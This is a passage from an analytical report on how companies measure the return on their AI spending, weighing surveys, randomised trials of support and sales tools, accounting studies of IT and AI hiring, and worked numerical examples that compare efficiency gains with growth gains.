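Take a company with 2,000 employees, revenue of $600 million and an operating profit of $60 million. It spends $300,000 on AI, which helps the sales team find customers, and earns an ROI of 50%. The gain is then $450,000 before the cost of the AI. If the company keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the goods and delivery, it needs $1.8 million of extra sales to make that gain:

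$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 1.5}{0.25} = 1{,}800{,}000$$

People at this company could give the three surveys different answers, and all would be right. With the same number of staff, sales per employee rise by 0.3%. Ordinary changes in prices and demand could easily hide a rise that small, so an executive in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues would probably answer "no effect". Operating profit rises by $150,000, or 0.25%, which might or might not be enough for someone to tell McKinsey that AI had contributed. The sales director, who knows that each dollar spent on AI returned $1.50, could tell Wharton that the return was strongly positive.

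If the same AI had saved $450,000 in payments to outside suppliers, profit would have risen by the same amount and sales per employee wouldn't have changed.

This explanation works less well for companies that spend heavily. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the median business in the top 1% spent $7,400 per employee in July alone. The top 10% spent roughly $650, and the typical company spent about $12 or less. The table shows how a 50% ROI would affect the example company at different spending levels, assuming the whole gain comes from extra sales.

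| AI spending per employee per year | Total AI spending | Gain before the cost of AI | Extra sales | Rise in sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $0.3 million | $0.45 million | $1.8 million | 0.3% |
| $2,500 | $5 million | $7.5 million | $30 million | 5% |
| $7,800 | $15.6 million | $23.4 million | $93.6 million | 15.6% |

The first row is close to a year of spending at the typical company's July rate, and the last is a year at the rate of the top 10%. An executive could easily overlook a rise of 0.3% but not one of 15.6%. If a company in the last row reports a strong return and no change in sales per employee, the gain must have come mainly from cheaper supplies or something else that doesn't affect that measure. In that case, the operating profit in its accounts should have risen by $7.8 million, or 13%. If profit hasn't changed either, and nothing else has lowered it, the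 return is probably not real.

Low spending on AI therefore explains the difference between Wharton's 80% and the other surveys only for companies that still spend modestly. As AI budgets grow, this explanation becomes weaker, and reports of strong returns should become easier to check against profit.

### The 3% of projects with a financial result

Stoller (2026) wrote in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, published in Fortune on 30 November, that S&P 500 companies report a financial result, such as cost savings or new revenue, for just 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects. Most of the benefits they report are time savings. Among the 479 projects that name Anthropic or its Claude models, about 2.5%, or roughly 12, have a reported financial result.

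The 3% figure comes from the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute, whose chief executive is Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT. MIT News describes the institute as a new venture of Cheek's that ranks 337 companies in the S&P 500 by how they deploy AI. The institute bases that ranking on public material such as earnings calls, regulatory filings, job postings and LinkedIn profiles, according to Vereckey's *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*. If it found the 17,000 projects in the same way, the 3% is the share for which somebody published a financial result. The other 97% would then include projects that failed, projects too new to judge, and profitable projects whose results the companies didn't publish.

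Companies have good reasons not to publish specific returns from AI. One that promises investors a 20% saving, for example, may have to explain itself if the saving disappears. CIO Dive reports that an analysis of 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed American companies submit to the financial regulator, found more than 20 cases in which Fortune 500 companies warned investors that there was "no assurance" AI would bring the results they hoped for. Almost all the companies that gave concrete returns were big sellers of AI infrastructure, such as Nvidia, which profit when other companies buy AI.

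But companies also like to publicise success, and investors have been asking for evidence that AI pays. If hundreds of large companies had many projects with large, provable gains, they would probably have published figures for more than 3% of projects. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often projects pay off, but better evidence that such gains are still uncommon.

The institute counted projects, not companies, which also matters. Seventeen thousand projects would be 34 for each company in the S&P 500. If each project had an independent 3% chance of a published financial result, about 64% of companies would have at least one. The successes probably cluster in fewer companies than that. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found no quantifiable benefits at 75% of the companies it examined, while the other 25% cited some. In a similar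 analysis, Goldman Sachs found that only 10% of S&P 500 companies noted an effect in specific uses of AI. Axios calls Morgan Stanley's count subjective, and the gap between 25% and 10% suggests that such counts depend a good deal on what an analyst accepts as a benefit.

Cheek told Stoller that far too many organisations look for short-term financial wins, which are generally cost cuts such as dropping suppliers or laying people off. But one of the few successes in Stoller's article is a cost cut of that kind. The pizza company Domino's spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices and promotions, and used to pay a consulting team thousands of dollars a month for the work, according to Brainbase Labs, the firm that runs the agents. If the consultants charged $3,000 a month, the ROI would be about 2,700%, but the saving would be about $35,000 a year, less than a thousandth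 of one percent of Domino's revenue.

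## Experiments that measured output or sales

Domino's could work out its saving by comparing two bills, but most companies would need to know how many questions their staff would have answered, or how much they would have sold, without the AI. Researchers have estimated this for a few tools by comparing people who had the AI with similar people who didn't. One of the best-known studies measured efficiency and another measured growth, but neither calculated an ROI.

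### Support agents who resolved more problems

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small American firms in text chats that last about 40 minutes. The AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, follows the chat and suggests replies and links to technical documents, which the agent can use, edit or ignore.

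The main outcome, the number of problems an agent resolved per hour, rose by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Agents took about 9% less time to finish each chat and handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed, so the agents weren't simply rushing customers.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the budget limited the number of users, so members of the same team started at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it or never got it.

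A simple comparison would have been badly wrong. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never received it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the agents who received it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour. Agents also improve with practice, and those who never had the AI went from about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 in their first eight to ten months. The researchers dealt with this by measuring how much each agent changed after getting the assistant and subtracting the change among other agents over the same months. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. As an equation, it is

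$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of problems agent $i$ resolves per hour in month $t$. $\delta_t$ covers anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual level, $X_{it}$ is the agent's time in the job, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the effect of the AI. Controlling only for month and location, $\beta$ is 0.47 problems an hour, or 24%. Adding each agent's usual level and time in the job lowers it to 0.30, or 15%, so a company that left out those two controls would have overstated the gain by more than half.

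The 15% could be too high because managers decided who got the assistant first, and they may have picked people who were about to improve anyway. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, but the researchers had no records of which agents were in its control group, so they used all the other agents as the comparison. A further check, based on when the first person on each team got the assistant, gave a larger effect of 0.55 problems an hour.

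The least skilled fifth of agents gained most, resolving 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. New agents also gained far more than those with over a year in the job. The developers had trained the AI on past chats, giving extra weight to top performers' chats, so it probably passed top performers' methods on to beginners. The best agents had little to learn from it, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

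*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer randomised test at the Chinese company Alibaba, which also found large differences between workers. AI made one fifth of the service agents respond about 12% faster and another fifth about 9% slower. Customers of the agents who slowed down were also more likely to contact support again. A company that tried the tool on only one of these groups could misjudge its effect on everyone else.

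An agent who resolves 15% more problems per hour needs about 13% less time to resolve the same number. Whether the software company saved money depends on what it did with that time, and the study has no data on wages or total staffing. The study did find that fewer new agents quit, which counting hours would not show. Industry estimates put the cost of losing a support agent in the United States at $10,000 to $20,000.

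Agents also seem to have learned from the AI assistant. After a few months of using it, they finished chats faster than before even when it was down, though outages were rare and the estimates are rough. A manager who tried to measure the assistant's value by switching it off for a week would therefore have undervalued it.

### Seven AI tools at an online retailer

The main evidence on growth comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* and revised in June 2026. The paper analyses seven generative AI tools that a large cross-border shopping platform tested between September 2023 and June 2024. In six of the tests, the platform randomly assigned shoppers to either the AI tool or its usual service. In the seventh, it randomly assigned products.

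Because the groups were large and random, the researchers didn't need corrections like those in the support study. The five tests with detailed sales data ranged from about 44,600 shoppers to 13.7 million. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain.

| AI tool | What the comparison group got | Sales | Share who bought | Average spending per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
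| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | +16.3% | +21.7% | -4.5%* |
| Search that interprets what shoppers mean | Basic translation of the search | +2.9% | +1.2% | +1.5%* |
| Product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% | +1.3% | +0.8%* |
| Marketing messages to phones | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6%* | +3.0% | -1.3%* |
| Titles for Google adverts (per product) | Titles written by people | -4.5%* | -2.3%* | -2.3%* |
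| Help with disputed card payments | Human workers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Live translation of support chats | Support in English only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

For the last two tools, the platform's own analysts reported a 15% higher success rate in payment disputes and a 5.2% rise in customer satisfaction, but the researchers did not get the data to check these figures.

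Sales rose mainly because more people bought something. Sales per shopper equal the share who buy multiplied by what each buyer spends, so for the chatbot

$$1.217 \times 0.955 \approx 1.16$$

which is the 16% increase. About 6% of shoppers bought something without the chatbot and a little over 7% with it. They did not return more of their purchases, so there is no sign that the chatbot talked people into things they didn't want.

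In a seven-day company test of an AI system that adjusts the ranking of recommended products, sales per user rose by about 4% (*Let the Agent Steer* (2026)). Almost all of the increase came from larger orders, since the number of orders per user rose by only 0.2%.

The chatbot's 16.3% sales gain was relative to offering customers no help at all. Fang and colleagues separately compared the chatbot with human agents and found no significant difference in sales. The same chatbot can therefore bring growth to a shop where nobody used to answer questions, but it mainly improves efficiency where staff already did. A manager who used it to replace staff and measured only sales would probably conclude that it had achieved nothing. There is weaker evidence that a chatbot that passed difficult questions on to people sold 11.5% more than people alone.

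For English-language shoppers, the product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% where the existing description was missing or had fewer than 50 words, but had no significant effect where it was longer.

Two of the five tools with sales data had no detectable effect on sales. The advert titles probably failed because nobody had adapted the AI model to advertising, and it tended to drop popular phrases such as "New Arrival". Adverts with its titles got fewer views and clicks. The effect of the marketing messages is unclear because only about 40% of the shoppers assigned to the tool got messages written by AI, and roughly one person in 600 bought anything. Even with 13.7 million people, the results are compatible with anything from a 5% fall in sales to an 8% rise. The share of people who bought rose by 3%, so the messages may well have worked, but the platform would need a longer test to measure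 their effect on sales.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the tools together add between $4.63 and $5.18 in sales per shopper per year. The estimate is probably a little high because it includes the marketing messages but leaves out the advert titles, although chance could explain both results. It also assumes that gains from different tools add up and that effects measured in short tests last all year. More importantly, it is an estimate of sales, not profit. If the platform keeps 20 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods and delivery, $5 in sales leaves $1 per shopper before the cost of the AI. The researchers could not calculate an ROI because they did not have the full costs.

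One of the five researchers worked for the platform during the project, and two others consulted for it. Random assignment makes it hard for such ties to distort a comparison. But managers had chosen the tools they considered most promising, so we can't infer from the results how the average AI project would do.

### Trials that measured revenue or profit

In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no chatbot, a sales chatbot called Javo, or a similar chatbot based on a general-purpose AI model. The trial ran between May and September 2026. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot, with a 95% range of 5.1% to 14.9%. That average includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it is close to what a website owner would want to know. The revenue figure excludes refunds and cancelled bookings.

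On 20 of the websites, the trial also compared Javo with the owners' own chat staff. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought something or became a serious prospect, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. This fits the earlier result from the shopping platform, where the chatbot sold about as much as human agents did. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. However, Tannenbaum works for Javo's developer, which has an obvious interest in these numbers.

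The largest effect on revenue comes from a trial that tested case studies about AI rather than an AI tool. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 fast-growing start-ups, all of which got access to AI models and technical training. A random group also received case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practices, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The start-ups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

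This is the best evidence so far that looking for more uses of AI raises revenue, and it supports the idea that companies miss something when they use AI only for obvious savings. But the researchers didn't randomly assign ways of measuring returns, so it doesn't test the Wharton-GBK finding. A large company also shouldn't expect its revenue to nearly double. One start-up went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme, and the gains were largest among the top tenth. If ten start-ups each earn $10,000, and one then earns an extra $90,000, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, even though the other nine gained nothing.

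Few experiments have measured profit. One that did, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random group of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while the more successful owners may have gained over 15%.

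Both kinds of owner asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. In the support centre, by contrast, the AI helped the weakest workers most. Good judgment probably matters more for a shop owner, who has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits the business and may wait months to find out. A support agent gets a suggested answer to one specific question and soon sees whether it worked.

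### An invented example with two verdicts

None of these experiments combines savings, sales and costs for one tool, so here is an invented example that does. An online shop pays $600,000 a year for an AI assistant in its sales chat. The staff who answer the chat cost $6 million a year, and the assistant saves 10% of their time, worth $600,000. The shop lowers its staff costs by only half that amount, by not replacing some of the people who leave. The rest of the time saved makes shifts slightly quieter. The efficiency gain is therefore $300,000 a year.

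The shop also runs a test in which a random half of its visitors get the assistant. With it, 4.2% of visits end in a purchase, compared with 4.0% without it. Over the shop's 10 million visits a year, that comes to

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times (0.042 - 0.040) = 20{,}000$$

extra purchases. Each one leaves the shop with a margin of $40 after it has paid for the product, delivery and card fees, so the gain from sales is $800,000. The ROI depends on which of these gains the shop counts:

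| What the shop counts | Gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| Real savings on staff | $300,000 | -50% |
| Margin on extra purchases | $800,000 | 33% |
| Both | $1,100,000 | 83% |

A manager who counts only savings would report a heavy loss and might cancel an assistant that leaves the shop $500,000 a year better off. A manager who counts only sales would keep it but underestimate its value. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, but if they answered the Wharton-GBK survey, the one who measures growth would report a better return from the same tool. By contrast, an AI tool that checks invoices might save a lot of money but would have an ROI of -100% if measured by sales alone.

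The shop can add the two gains together because they don't overlap. If it had instead moved staff to another sales chat and counted the margin on their sales there, it couldn't also count their wages as a saving, because it would still be paying them.

The example uses margin because most of the money from a sale goes to covering its costs. If the average purchase is $100, the 20,000 extra purchases bring in $2 million in revenue. Counting all of that as a gain would give an ROI of 233% instead of 33%. With a margin of $25 per purchase, the gain would be only $500,000 and the ROI would be -17%. The margin must be at least $30 per purchase for the assistant to pay for itself through sales alone.

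A dollar saved on wages adds a full dollar to profit before tax. In this shop, that is the same profit as $2.50 in extra revenue would bring. A department that compares hours saved with revenue gained, without converting either into profit, will nearly always find the revenue growth more impressive.

### Crediting the right sales to AI

Savings are usually easier to trace to the AI than sales are. The shop can compare its chat times and wage bill before and after it introduces the assistant, though it still has to allow for gains from practice, as the support study did. A competitor's discount or a cold spring can easily change how many visitors buy something, but has little effect on how long it takes to answer a question.

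The assistant raises the purchase rate by 0.2 percentage points, an increase small enough that ordinary year-to-year changes could hide it. Without a random comparison, the shop might compare this year's purchase rate with last year's, or credit the assistant with every purchase that follows a chat. Suppose 500,000 visits include a chat with the assistant and 12% of those visits end in a purchase. The table shows the result each method would give for the same assistant.

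| Method | Purchases credited to AI | Margin | ROI from sales alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | 20,000 | $0.8 million | 33% |
| Comparison with last year, when the rate was 3.8% | 40,000 | $1.6 million | 167% |
| Comparison with last year, when the rate was 4.2% | 0 | $0 | -100% |
| Every purchase after a chat | 60,000 | $2.4 million | 300% |

The second row overstates the AI's effect because it includes gains from a good year for the whole shop. In the third row, a bad year obscures the effect. The last row includes sales that the AI didn't cause, since people who ask whether a jacket comes in green are often close to buying it, and many would have bought it without an answer.

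Even a randomised test can have a version of this problem if it counts only sales linked to the AI. *AIGQ* (2026) reports a thirty-day test of AI-generated search suggestions on the shopping site Taobao, where attributed orders rose by 10.3%. If these are the orders that followed a click on a suggestion, some of the shoppers might otherwise have typed the search themselves and bought the same thing. Taobao's total sales could then have risen by much less. Counting everything each group buys, whether or not people use the AI, avoids the problem.

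The test also has to be large. If the shop had one million visits in each half of its test, the 95% margin of error on the 0.2-point difference would be about 0.055 points. The yearly gain could then be from about $580,000 to $1.02 million, and the ROI from sales could be from -3% to 70%. So two million visits would be enough to show that the assistant raises sales, but not quite enough to be sure that it pays for itself. Most departments have far fewer customers, and a team that sells machinery to 200 factories could hardly run such a test.

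Many departments that measure AI by growth are probably comparing this year's sales with last year's, or counting the customers who used the AI. Counting customers usually overstates the AI's effect, and so does comparing years when business is improving. Some of the strong returns that the survey's growth group reported could be sales the companies would have made without AI.

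## What company accounts show about pursuing revenue or cutting costs

A company's accounts record all its sales and costs, regardless of who claims credit for them. Long before generative AI, researchers were using accounts to study whether improvements pay off more by raising revenue or by lowering costs, and they mostly found that raising revenue pays off more. However, they studied what companies pursue, rather than what departments measure, which is the subject of the Wharton-GBK finding.

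What a department measures may not show whether it uses AI to pursue growth. A drug company's laboratory might use AI to find new medicines but report only the hours it saves. An airline's call centre might use AI to shorten calls but report ticket sales, as it always has. If AI pays off mainly through growth, the laboratory should do better than the call centre, but the Wharton-GBK survey would put the laboratory in the efficiency-only group and the call centre in the growth group.

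### Raising revenue, cutting costs or both

*Getting Return on Quality* (Rust, Moorman and Dickson, 2002) examines how large American companies tried to profit from better products and processes. One way is to please customers, as American Airlines hoped to do when it spent $700 million on more legroom. Another is to work more efficiently, as Lehigh Valley Hospital did by building an information system that shortened patients' stays and lowered its operating costs.

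In 1997 the researchers surveyed 186 managers in 71 business units. The managers rated how strongly their division agreed with statements about costs, such as "The purpose of quality improvements is to reduce costs". The statements about revenue were mostly about satisfying and keeping customers. A third set tested for a "dual emphasis", which meant trying to raise revenue and cut costs at the same time.

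Rust and colleagues then compared each unit's scores with three results: the managers' own ratings of financial performance, the company's 1998 return on assets (profit divided by the value of what it owns), and its stock return that year, adjusted for company size. The table shows how many standard deviations each result rose or fell when an emphasis was one standard deviation stronger. An asterisk marks a figure that chance could easily explain.

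| Emphasis | Managers' ratings | Return on assets | Stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Cost | -0.04* | 0.21* | -0.19* |
| Both | -0.22* | 0.09* | -0.46 |

Revenue is the only emphasis with a clear benefit, and emphasising both revenue and cost cutting seems to have hurt stock returns. But these results are less solid than they look. The simple correlation between revenue emphasis and return on assets was only 0.09. The strong result appeared after the researchers replaced each unit's survey scores with scores predicted from the company's return on assets between 1989 and 1992. They did this to remove the influence of hidden differences between companies, assuming that profits from those years were unrelated to whatever else affected profits in 1998. That assumption fails if something lasting, such as a famous brand, made a company profitable in both periods.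 The apparent benefit of emphasising revenue could then come from the brand instead.

The stock market result is also weak. It comes from 45 business units, and the benefit of emphasising revenue narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores for revenue and dual emphasis were closely correlated (0.66), so their effects are hard to separate. Dual emphasis on its own had a slightly positive correlation with stock returns, and the relationship became negative only when the researchers controlled for the other factors.

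The survey addresses measurement more directly than most research, because Rust and colleagues asked whether managers should distinguish between quality improvements by their effect on customers or by how much they save. A division that agrees with one of these statements has more or less chosen how to measure quality improvements. However, the researchers deliberately recruited companies that already measured the financial return on quality. Their results therefore can't show what happens when a company starts measuring, and companies with such programmes may be better managed than most.

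### Trying to do both and succeeding

The poor result for dual emphasis is hard to reconcile with the Wharton-GBK finding, because many departments in the growth group probably track efficiency too. But in *Dual Emphasis and the Long-Term Financial Impact of Customer Satisfaction*, Mittal and colleagues (2005) followed 77 American companies over time and found that customer satisfaction was more strongly linked to long-term financial performance in those that had achieved a dual emphasis.

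The studies reach different conclusions mainly because Rust and colleagues asked what divisions were trying to do, while Mittal and colleagues looked at companies that had succeeded. Suppose companies that pursue only revenue earn an 8% return on assets, and ten others try to please customers and cut costs together. Three of the ten succeed and earn 12%, while the other seven only partly succeed and earn 4%, so the ten average 6.4%. A researcher who counts all ten will advise against doing both, but one who counts only the three successes will recommend it.

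The timing also differs. Rust and colleagues looked at accounts for the year after their survey. A hotel chain that makes check-in both cheaper and more pleasant pays for software and training in the first year, but may wait several years for guests to return more often. Mittal and colleagues conclude that achieving both is desirable in the long run, though working towards it may be less rewarding in the short run.

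The main weakness of their study is that a company can't simply choose to succeed at both pleasing customers and cutting costs. Companies that manage both may have unusually good managers, who would probably have done well with any strategy. The study also tests how much customer satisfaction is worth in different kinds of company, not directly which strategy earns most. In later research on mergers, described by Social Science Space (2014), companies again benefited from a dual emphasis, contrary to what the researchers called conventional wisdom.

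Whether this applies to AI depends on why doing both is hard. Rust and colleagues suggest that a fixed budget may be too small for two programmes, and that cost cuts may demoralise the staff who deal with customers. A single AI tool can sometimes avoid the budget problem. The sales assistant in the earlier example saved staff time and increased purchases for one fee. The morale problem would remain if the shop used the assistant to justify dismissing half its sales staff and the rest stopped caring about customers.

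### How spending on technology raised profits

In *Information Technology and Firm Profitability*, Mithas, Tafti and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the revenue and cost effects of spending on information technology (IT), using data on more than 400 companies around the world from 1998 to 2003. The spending figures came from a yearly survey of senior IT executives and included hardware, software, staff, training and support, according to *IT and firm profitability* (2009), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business.

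The researchers estimated how much sales, operating expenses and profit per employee rose with each extra dollar of IT spending per employee. They adjusted for year, company size and industry. The table gives the results for the 143 companies with data for all six years. An asterisk again marks a result that chance could easily explain.

| Per employee | Change for each extra dollar of IT spending |
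|---|---|
| Sales | +$11.15 |
| Operating expenses | +$0.04* |
| Profit | +$1.21 |

To find out how much of the extra profit came through sales, Mithas and colleagues estimated profit again with sales and operating expenses in the equation. Each extra dollar of sales went with about 4 cents of extra profit, so the part that came through sales is

$$11.15 \times 0.04 \approx 0.45$$

or 45 cents. The same calculation for operating expenses gives about half a cent. This supports the researchers' conclusion that IT raised profits through revenue rather than lower operating costs. But 45 cents is only 37% of the $1.21. Another 73 cents of profit went with IT spending in a way that neither sales nor operating expenses explained.

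Some of those 73 cents could be cost savings. In 1998 the average company in the full sample had, per employee, about $338,000 in sales, $41,000 in operating expenses and $20,000 in profit. The remaining $277,000 went to costs that the operating-expense measure leaves out, probably including materials and goods for resale. If a carmaker used IT to waste less steel, its profit would rise but its operating expenses might not change. The study is therefore better evidence that IT raised revenue than that it failed to cut costs.

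The profit figure is also suspiciously high. If companies could really earn $1.21 a year from each extra dollar of IT, most should have been spending far more on it. High IT spending was probably partly a sign of other strengths. *Information Technology as an Enabler of Growth in Firms* (Mitra, 2005) found that companies expecting high growth spent more on IT as their spare cash increased, while those expecting low growth kept their IT spending constant. So growth can lead to IT spending as well as result from it.

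Mithas and colleagues tested for this by using the previous year's IT spending to predict the current year's, and their result held up. But the previous year's spending accounted for 98% of the variation in the current year's. A company with a popular product and plenty of cash would have spent heavily on IT in both years, so the test could hardly separate the effect of IT from the effect of the product.

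Outsiders can't check the IT spending data either. Computerwoche's *IT investments deliver profits, study finds* reports that the data came from a large IT consulting firm that the researchers had agreed not to name. A later study of about 300 American multinationals by Mithas and two colleagues, covered by UMD Right Now, also found that IT raised profits by increasing revenue rather than cutting costs.

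### What happened at companies that hired AI specialists

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence from company accounts that AI itself brings growth. Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the researchers counted how many people each company employed to work on it.

They first used job adverts to find out which skills go with AI. For each of about 15,000 skills, they calculated

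$$\frac{\text{adverts asking for the skill and for core AI skills}}{\text{adverts asking for the skill}}$$

where the core AI skills were artificial intelligence itself, machine learning, language processing and computer vision. TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. The researchers then searched a database of 535 million people's job histories for the 67 skills most closely related to AI. They counted someone as an AI worker if one of these skills appeared in the person's job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around that time.

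By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.04% of the staff of listed American companies in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. The shares are small, but they show which companies were building their own AI.

The main analysis compares changes at 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. The table shows the extra growth in each outcome at companies where the share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more.

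| Outcome | Extra growth |
|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5% |
| Employees | 18.1% |
| Operating expenses | 19.1% |
| Stock market value | 22.3% |
| Patents on products | About 23% |
| Patents on processes | No clear difference |
| Sales per worker | No clear difference |

The companies also registered about 13% more trademarks, which usually accompany new products or services. This increase could more easily be due to chance than the rise in product patents. Together, these results suggest that AI helped companies make and sell new things. If AI had mainly made existing work cheaper, we'd expect more patents on processes, and costs that rose more slowly than sales.

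Hiring AI workers was linked to extra sales growth of about 20% among the largest third of companies in each industry, but among the smallest third there was no clear link once the researchers took other differences into account. Babina and colleagues think large companies gain more because they have more data for AI to learn from. The study is therefore more relevant to the large companies in the Wharton-GBK survey than to small businesses.

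### Why faster growth is not the same as a high return

Suppose a food manufacturer with sales of $1 billion and costs of $900 million hires AI specialists, who help it develop new products. After eight years, its sales and costs are both 19% higher than they would otherwise have been. Its profit is $119 million instead of $100 million, but it still keeps 10 cents of each dollar of sales.

The extra $19 million a year would be an excellent return if the company had spent $20 million in total, but a poor one if the new products needed factories costing $500 million. Babina and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as the ROI of AI. They also say companies should not expect the same growth from hiring AI workers without changing anything else.

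Productivity gains could still come later, since companies often spend years learning to use a new technology before output per worker rises. The researchers compared AI hiring up to 2014 with productivity up to 2018 and found no delayed effect, but that left only a few years for gains to appear.

### Whether AI caused the growth

A company that is already growing can afford more specialists, so Babina and colleagues checked whether growth came before AI hiring. Companies that hired more AI workers in a given year had not been growing faster than others beforehand, but their sales began to grow faster two to three years later. Earlier growth is therefore unlikely to explain the hiring, though a company could have hired AI workers because it expected to grow.

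The researchers therefore looked for something that affected a company's hiring of AI workers but had nothing to do with its prospects, and used the universities where its science and technology staff had studied. Some universities were already strong in AI research before 2010, when few businesses wanted AI graduates. Companies that recruited from those universities would have found it easier to hire AI specialists once demand rose.

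One insurer might have 30% of its technical staff from such universities and another 5%. If the first later hired more AI workers and grew faster, and if its choice of universities affected growth only through AI, the difference in growth must be due to AI. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. With all the controls included, the estimate is extra sales growth of about 32% for a one-standard-deviation rise in AI workers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to more than 60%, so the result supports an effect on sales but leaves its size highly uncertain.

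The assumption about universities may not hold, because graduates of a university that is strong in AI may bring other useful skills, and companies near those universities may benefit from a booming local economy. Babina and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for links with highly ranked universities and with universities strong in other areas of computer science. They also compared companies within the same state, which lowered the estimate from 47% to 32%. Location therefore seems to explain part of the original result, and differences between cities in the same state could explain more.

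Still, this study is a more serious attempt to establish cause than the other studies of company accounts, and it points towards growth. However, it doesn't cover how companies measure AI. Two companies with the same number of AI workers would look identical in the data even if one judged them by new products and the other by hours saved.

### What has changed since generative AI

The data on AI workers end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. Most of the AI in the study used a company's own data to predict things such as which loans would go unpaid or how many spare parts a warehouse needed, and specialists had to build it. Today a company can give a chatbot to 10,000 clerks without hiring any AI specialists. The clerks might save time on emails and never work on a new product, so efficiency could make up a larger share of the gains from generative AI than it did of the gains from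 older AI.

The measured effect of IT on profit has changed in the past. Most studies that used data from before the mid-1990s found no effect, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, while Mithas and colleagues found a large one for newer systems. It would be risky to assume that AI from 2015 and AI from 2026 affect profit in the same way.

*AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) uses a measure better suited to AI that companies buy. Its database records which IT products companies installed, where and when, and covers about 90% of the world's IT purchasing. A company that installed an AI product but hired no specialists would count as an adopter. The installation dates also make it easier to check whether a change in the company came before or after the AI.

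Acharya and colleagues measure innovation by patents, and sensibly date each one by when the company applied for it. Many patents never earn anything, so an increase in patents after a company adopts AI would be evidence of innovation but not yet of higher revenue. Patent counts also miss some profitable innovations, because a bank or retailer can introduce a new service without patenting it. And since patents take time to approve, a measure that counts only granted patents will miss some of the most recent inventions.

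The S&P 500 study mentioned earlier found no consistent link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. That doesn't rule out growth. Companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s increased their sales and staff together, so their revenue per employee barely changed. Researchers studying AI and growth therefore need to measure total sales as well as sales per employee.

That explanation doesn't reconcile the growth claim with the four-country survey of executives, whose results imply that at least 79% saw no effect on either sales per employee or employment. If they are right, AI didn't change total sales at their companies. So by January 2026, generative AI had not yet produced growth that most executives could see, even if the earlier kind of AI had.

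### How much a growth measure could add

Suppose the accounts are right that growth projects pay better. A growth measure would then raise returns only if it led a department to choose more of them. We can work out how much difference that might make with invented returns of 30% on growth projects and 10% on efficiency projects. If $s$ is the share of the AI budget that goes to growth projects, the department's average ROI in percent is

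$$30s + 10(1 - s)$$

| Share of budget spent on growth projects | Average ROI |
|---|---|
| 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 28% |

If a department's growth projects earn three times as much as its other projects, and adopting a measure raises their share of its budget from 40% to 50%, its ROI rises by only 2 percentage points. To gain 10 points, it would have to move half of its total budget to growth projects. An airline's call centre might have no growth projects to fund, in which case counting tickets more carefully would not change its ROI.

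The real gain could be even smaller, because a sensible department chooses its best projects first. If its existing growth projects earn 30% but the next one available would earn 12%, moving a tenth of the budget to that project from efficiency projects that earn 10% would raise the average ROI by only 0.2 percentage points. To estimate the effect of measuring AI by growth, researchers would need to know which projects a department chose because of that measure and what those projects earned, but company accounts record neither.
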